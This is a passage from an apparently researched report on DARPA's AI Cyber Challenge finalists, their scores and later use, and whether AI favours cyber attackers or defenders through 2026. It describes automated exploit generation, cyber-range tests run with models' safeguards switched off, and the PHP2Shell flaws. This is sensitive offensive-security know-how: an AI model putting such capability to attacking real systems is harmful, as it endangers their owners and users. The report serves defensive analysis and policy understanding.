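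Atlantis had a line of code that skipped any file with "fuzz" in its path, to avoid altering the harnesses. Team Atlanta recalls discovering, a few hours before the deadline, that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of practice projects, so Atlantis would have skipped every file in them. The team fixed the rule, but later found that no project in the final had such a name.

### Buttercup, RoboDuck and the other finalists

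Trail of Bits and the security company Theori made nearly opposite choices about how much to leave to language models. Buttercup, from Trail of Bits, followed fixed steps set by its engineers and used models only where conventional tools fell short. The team believed that well-defined tasks did not need the strongest reasoning models, so it relied on cheaper ones such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini. A model wrote inputs to help the fuzzer reach unexplored functions. Four agents worked in sequence to produce patches. The first found the cause of the flaw, the second chose a strategy, the third wrote the patch, and the fourth examined failures and advised on the next attempt. When looking for the cause, Buttercup compared up to 15 PoVs for the same flaw. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that Buttercup submitted the contest's largest patch, of more than 300 lines, and also scored with a one-line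 patch.

Theori's RoboDuck gave its agents much more freedom and began with suspected bugs instead of crashes. Language models and Infer, a static analyser from Meta, proposed candidates. A model then sorted them, and RoboDuck used the probabilities the model assigned to its own words as a measure of confidence. For a promising candidate, one agent looked for an input that reached the suspicious line, and another tried to make the program crash there. If no PoV appeared, RoboDuck could still write a patch after waiting at least 45 minutes and checking how well its earlier patches had done. Team Atlanta credits RoboDuck with three correct patches made this way. Atlantis could also patch without a PoV, but its builders turned the feature off to protect their accuracy.

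RoboDuck got about 20 of its 63 counted patches right, and Buttercup got 19 of 24. Most of RoboDuck's errors came in bursts on a few challenges, so its method was not equally unreliable on all of them. Before the accuracy penalty, RoboDuck led Buttercup by about 227 points to 220. The penalty took 16.3 points from RoboDuck and 0.6 from Buttercup, which put RoboDuck's developer, Theori, in third place and cut its prize from $3 million to $1.5 million.

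The other four finalists differed just as much:

- FuzzingBrain, from the team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, ran 23 independent strategies, and AI tools had written over 90% of its code.
- Artiphishell, from Shellphish, the group behind Mechanical Phish, coordinated 53 components and fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submission.
- BugBuster, from 42-b3yond-6ug, relied on conventional fuzzing and earned the second-highest PoV score, but a bug in its submission code cost it most of its patch points.
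- Lacrosse, from a team of the same name, used a task distributor written in Lisp to share work among fuzzers and several language models.

### The scores and what explains them

The scored round began on 26 June 2025 and lasted about 143 hours. Each machine had up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits for 53 challenges, of which 48 counted. DARPA announced the result at DEF CON in August. Team Atlanta won $4 million with almost as many points as the next two teams combined.

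| Team | Total | PoVs | Patches | Alert reviews | Bundles | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | $57,800 |
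| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | $7,800 |

*SoK* concludes that stability accounts for most of the gap. Atlantis scored in all seven phases of the round, while Buttercup and RoboDuck almost stopped scoring after the third and fourth, respectively. The likely cause was a Wireshark challenge whose 47 compiled harnesses filled about a terabyte of disk. Lacrosse's main scheduler ran out of memory early, and the system produced more than 1,200 PoVs, all for the same flaw. Atlantis also failed silently on every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for office documents.

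Members of three finalist teams (Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse) wrote this analysis with the contest's organisers, and Team Atlanta helped fund it. It implies that the winner's rivals lost more because of breakdowns than because of weaker methods. That conclusion does not especially favour the winner, though it is favourable to Lacrosse. The scores and their timing come from the official database, but the causes of the breakdowns are less certain because teams chose which logs to send.

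A laboratory test supports the conclusion. Plain fuzzing, with no language model, found 34 of the 63 planted flaws over three runs. When given the PoVs, MultiRetrieval alone correctly patched 31 flaws, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code patched 33. *SoK* estimates that a machine applying these basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. The comparison is generous because the test excluded the scheduling and disk problems that had stopped real entrants.

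Language models still made a clear difference. Plain fuzzing found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often need a meaningful structure. The finalists found 22 flaws that plain fuzzing missed, 15 of them in delta scans, where a model could use the code change to decide where to look. Some of the 22 required compressed or encoded inputs, and a model could work out the format from the code. None of the machines could handle long chains of encryption and encoding.

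Correct patches were harder to recognise than correct PoVs. When experts read the laboratory patches that had passed every automatic test, they rejected 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of MultiRetrieval's. One rejected patch stopped a crash in an image library but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Atlantis and Buttercup did better in the contest, where about 16% of Atlantis's patches and 21% of Buttercup's were wrong.

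### DARPA's totals

At the ceremony, program manager Andrew Carney reported that the machines had together found 77% of the synthetic vulnerabilities and patched 61%, or 54 and 43 out of 70 (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). The organisers later recounted and decided that there had been only 63 synthetic vulnerabilities, the number that *SoK* also uses. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives 86% and 68%. It describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 vulnerabilities and 80% of the 54 found.

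The machines also found 18 zero-days, six in C and 12 in Java, and patched 11, all in Java. *SoK* later counted 25 zero-days, 12 of them patched. Some may have been of little use to an attacker, because any crash a harness could reach was eligible. In three Java projects with no planted flaws, the crashes Atlantis tried to patch came from unhandled number or index errors and from running out of memory.

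Teams submitted a patch after 45 minutes on average, compared with two hours in the semifinal. Carney put the cost at about $152 per successful task, which could be a PoV, a patch, a review or a bundle. Finding and fixing a flaw cost much more. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, which at $152 per success would mean about 2,360 successes, but *SoK* counts only 590 submissions, both right and wrong, after removing duplicates. The $152 figure probably includes repeated PoVs for the same flaw. Dividing the total by the 72 distinct flaws in DARPA's count gives about $5,000 per flaw, which is higher partly because several teams often paid to find the same one. Atlantis spent about $2,400 for each of the 43 flaws it found.

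## What the systems were used for, and whether attackers or defenders gain

### Mayhem after 2016

Mayhem became a commercial tool for testing software. *This bot hunts software bugs for the Pentagon* reports that China and Israel offered ForAllSecure contracts, but the company signed with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon group that brings new technology into the US military. The unit first asked the company to examine the control software of a passenger plane that also has a military version. Mayhem found a vulnerability within minutes, and the manufacturer confirmed and fixed it. The US Air Force, Navy and Army later used the tool, and around 2020 the Pentagon awarded ForAllSecure $45 million to expand its use.

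A large contract shows demand for a tool but is weak evidence of how many flaws it finds. Simonite reports a few individual findings, including a flaw in OpenWrt, software that runs on millions of networking devices, and another that earned two ForAllSecure interns a bounty from Netflix. At the internet company Cloudflare, the engineer David Haynes gave Mayhem some sample photographs, which it altered until one crashed the company's image-resizing program. Cloudflare then made Mayhem a standard part of its security work. Haynes said that most fuzzers were impractical in industry because they needed too much adjustment for each new program, and that Mayhem needed less.

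The commercial version kept fuzzing and symbolic execution, but Brumley left out the 2016 machine's ability to attack because he thought defence mattered more. In the aircraft case, the manufacturer supplied the repair.

In 2018 Brumley argued for automation because a new app appeared in Google's and Apple's stores every 13 seconds, far faster than people could inspect them. He wanted anyone, not just a program's developers, to be able to check it. He told Simonite that the CGC had shown that fully autonomous security was possible, but by then he was selling Mayhem as a tool to help human experts. He thought security came down to "how fast you can move". Ruoyu Wang, who had worked on Mechanical Phish, was less impressed with existing bug-finders. He said they could not help much with complex internet services because they could not determine what a program was for.

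### The AIxCC systems after the contest

All seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge had released their systems as open-source software by September 2025, according to DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025). Trail of Bits also released a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop. DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for finalists that brought their systems into the software behind critical infrastructure, to be paid in steps of $10,000, up to $200,000 a team.

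Free code and prize money make adoption easier, but announcing them doesn't show that any maintainer has adopted the systems. Trail of Bits' *Buttercup* page lists the system's contest results, talks and press coverage, but no outside project that uses it.

Results are less well documented. Tyler Nighswander of Theori, who had also been on the winning team in 2016, told DARPA that his team's practice runs had found real security bugs unknown to the software's maintainers, but he did not say how many. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), which describes the part of Team Atlanta's system that wrote patches, gives a more specific case. In the final, the system repaired a zero-day in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, and the team later found that its patch was identical to the one the project's maintainer adopted. The match is good evidence of the patch's quality, but it does not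 establish that the maintainer got the fix from the system.

PATCHISLAND sits between a continuously running fuzzer and a project's bug tracker, so developers receive a proposed patch and still have to decide what to do with it. Mayhem had similarly become a tool in a process that people run.

### The arguments about who gains

When the 2016 final ended, Mike Walker told DARPA that the contest would "speed the day" when attackers lost their "inherent advantage". DARPA cited estimates at the time that flaws went unrepaired for ten months on average. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits made a similar case on DARPA's 2025 podcast, saying that defenders have to protect everything all the time while an attacker needs to succeed only once. He said automation finally lets defenders work at the scale they need, at a price almost any organisation can afford. Others, including the security writer Bruce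 Schneier, have cited the CGC as early evidence that attacks can be automated. The 2016 finalists support either view, since each system both attacked and defended.

The dispute is about the offence–defence balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. Much of it starts from the fact that finding a flaw is useful to both. In one run that a criminal could also have done, Brumley's research group used Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux. Mayhem found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 exploits that opened a command shell, at $21 per exploit.

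Defenders can reply that a repair is permanent. An exploit stops working on every machine that installs the fix, so if the number of flaws is limited, defenders can eventually find and fix them all. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies, doubts that the flaws will run out soon. In Otto (2026), *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, he predicts that each generation of models could reveal hundreds more flaws in the same basic software. He also says that AI companies already know of thousands of bugs that they lack the capacity to check or fix.

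Defenders also have the source code and can search it before they release a program. This is less of an advantage with open-source software, because attackers can read the code too. For closed software, *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports a test by the security company XBOW in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without source code beat the older GPT-5 with it. XBOW found that interacting with the running system mattered more than reading its code. The test compared different models, though, and defenders can use the newer one too. XBOW also rated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exceptional at reasoning about source code. So having the code still helps defenders, but keeping it secret protects them less than it used to.

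The clearest argument favouring attackers is that, once a vulnerability is found, installing a patch everywhere usually takes longer than writing an exploit. In Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why AI may widen that gap. An exploit either works or fails, and automated tools handle such clear signals well, but defence has no equivalent. An attacker can also tolerate a failed attempt, whereas a defender works on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Mechanical Phish is a small example of the problem, since it would have placed higher in 2016 if it had never patched.

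Chismon replies that defenders can automate the safer tasks first, such as summarising reports of new threats for human analysts. The NCSC suggests judging each task by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Software makers can also give a patch to the largest operators before publishing it. Neither remedy closes the gap completely, and Chismon calls the safe automation of defensive actions an unsolved problem.

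### Why neither contest measures the balance

Machines attacked one another in the CGC, but the contest's conditions removed most of what is disputed about whether attackers or defenders gain. Every machine had the same hardware and received the same unfamiliar programs at the same moment. Each owner ran a single copy of each service and could decide alone to install a patch, though doing so took the service offline for one round. In real life, the author of a patch has to persuade many thousands of separate owners to install it, and an attacker can still target whoever is slowest to do so.

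How much defence helped also depended on the scoring rules. Patching had little value in the final, mainly because the organisers had dropped their own attacks.

Teams in AIxCC did not attack each other. A PoV only had to cause a crash, and a correct patch earned points whether or not anyone installed it. The average of 45 minutes that teams took to submit a patch therefore leaves out the steps after submission, when delays usually begin.

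Measuring whether attackers or defenders gain would require knowing how long it takes for most machines to run a fix, how long attackers take to build a reliable exploit, and how many break-ins happen in between. The events of 2026 allow rough estimates.

### What general-purpose models could do by late 2026

In March 2026 Stamos said that the discovery of flaws had sped up enormously, but that AI was not yet writing attack code that could get past the protections of modern processors. He thought this might take six months or a year. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, predicted a "perfect storm for offense" over the next year or two. Both men work for security companies, Mandia at Armadin and Stamos at Corridor, so they have a commercial interest in raising alarm. Stamos's forecast of AI's capability was about right.

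OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026) reports its perfect score on a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Ten years earlier, Mechanical Phish had failed to turn vulnerabilities into exploits in more than half of its cases, although the tests are too different for a direct comparison. With its safeguards off, Astra could also use previously unknown flaws to break into browsers with strong protections.

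OpenAI limited the released version to reviewing and patching code. That version refuses requests for proof-of-concept exploits. The restriction hinders defenders, who need such exploits to tell real flaws from false alarms, which is also why AIxCC rewarded PoVs. OpenAI planned to loosen the limits through a program called Daybreak, and it committed $1 billion to helping defenders of essential services use its models.

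A company's refusals restrict only the users of its own models. Johnson reports that cheaper models had become useful for hacking by August, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, which anyone can download and run. Six months earlier, models of this class lost track of moderately complex tasks. The newer ones are cheap enough for an attacker to run many times on the same problem, and they sometimes outperform a stronger model that way.

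The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of them, a small and weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build. Its design followed many practices that security experts recommend, and unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results. The figures below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

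| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer. According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its ranges before. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that such progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

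AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do, not what the public could get from them. The test also covers only attack, so it doesn't measure how much the same models would help the people who run such a network.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that had been in the software for more than a decade. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had noticed worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so nobody fixed them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that a small team of maintainers knew of the problem. In 2026 the security firm Calif developed working exploits with the help of AI.

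Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. Over several months, they arranged for the biggest web hosts to get the patches before the public release on 21 October. Whittaker reports that the secrecy largely held, but he and others still expected mass break-ins. When the patches came out, warnings filled headlines and social media, and organisations around the world hurried to respond (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*).

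Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, four days before the patches came out. Whittaker infers that a few highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Many more attempts followed soon after the release, and by the morning of 26 October a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 from over 600 addresses in 70 countries.

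SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public report, as of that afternoon, that any attempt had succeeded against a real organisation. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, which he had set up to make the attack easy. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, withdrew a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency. The headline of Ferreira's early November article describes the exploit as "ravaging" servers, which goes well beyond these accounts.

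The danger was still real. Trail of Bits, whose Buttercup system came second in AIxCC, built an exploit that its chief executive described as reliable against ordinary server configurations, but the company kept it private. The flaws were hard to exploit, and Whittaker thinks this and the early distribution of patches together prevented a wave of attacks, though he adds that defenders were also lucky.

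On 26 October Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, reported another serious flaw that would not get an emergency patch. A month later Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, described a flaw that reopened the original route of attack. Millions of sites and servers had still not installed the October patches when Whittaker wrote at the end of that month. In early December, Irei was still asking whether the industry had faced an emergency or overreacted.

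In this case, defenders searched first and had a two-year lead, but they lost it because they left unfixed the bugs they could not exploit. AI made that policy much riskier, since attackers may learn to exploit such bugs within a year. The staged release shows that defenders can offset slow patching when a few large hosts run much of the software, but it did much less for the owners of small or forgotten servers. The work also fell on the PHP Foundation, which has little money and says that bug reports are rising while its number of contributors stays about the same.

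### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

For most of 2026, AI visibly increased the number of repairs but not the number of attacks. In September, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June without a comparable rise in cyberattacks. In Martin (2026), *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, says the Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October. Experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation. These figures fit Walker's hopes fairly well, though they count patches issued rather than patches installed.

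Three weeks later, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers mostly combined cheap models with software that security professionals had written to test their clients' defences. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the NCSC stressed that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker had previously lacked.

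The first clear gain for attackers came from automating familiar break-ins and had little to do with finding zero-days, which both DARPA contests rewarded. Finding more bugs would have done little to help the victims, because the attackers used weaknesses that defenders already knew about.
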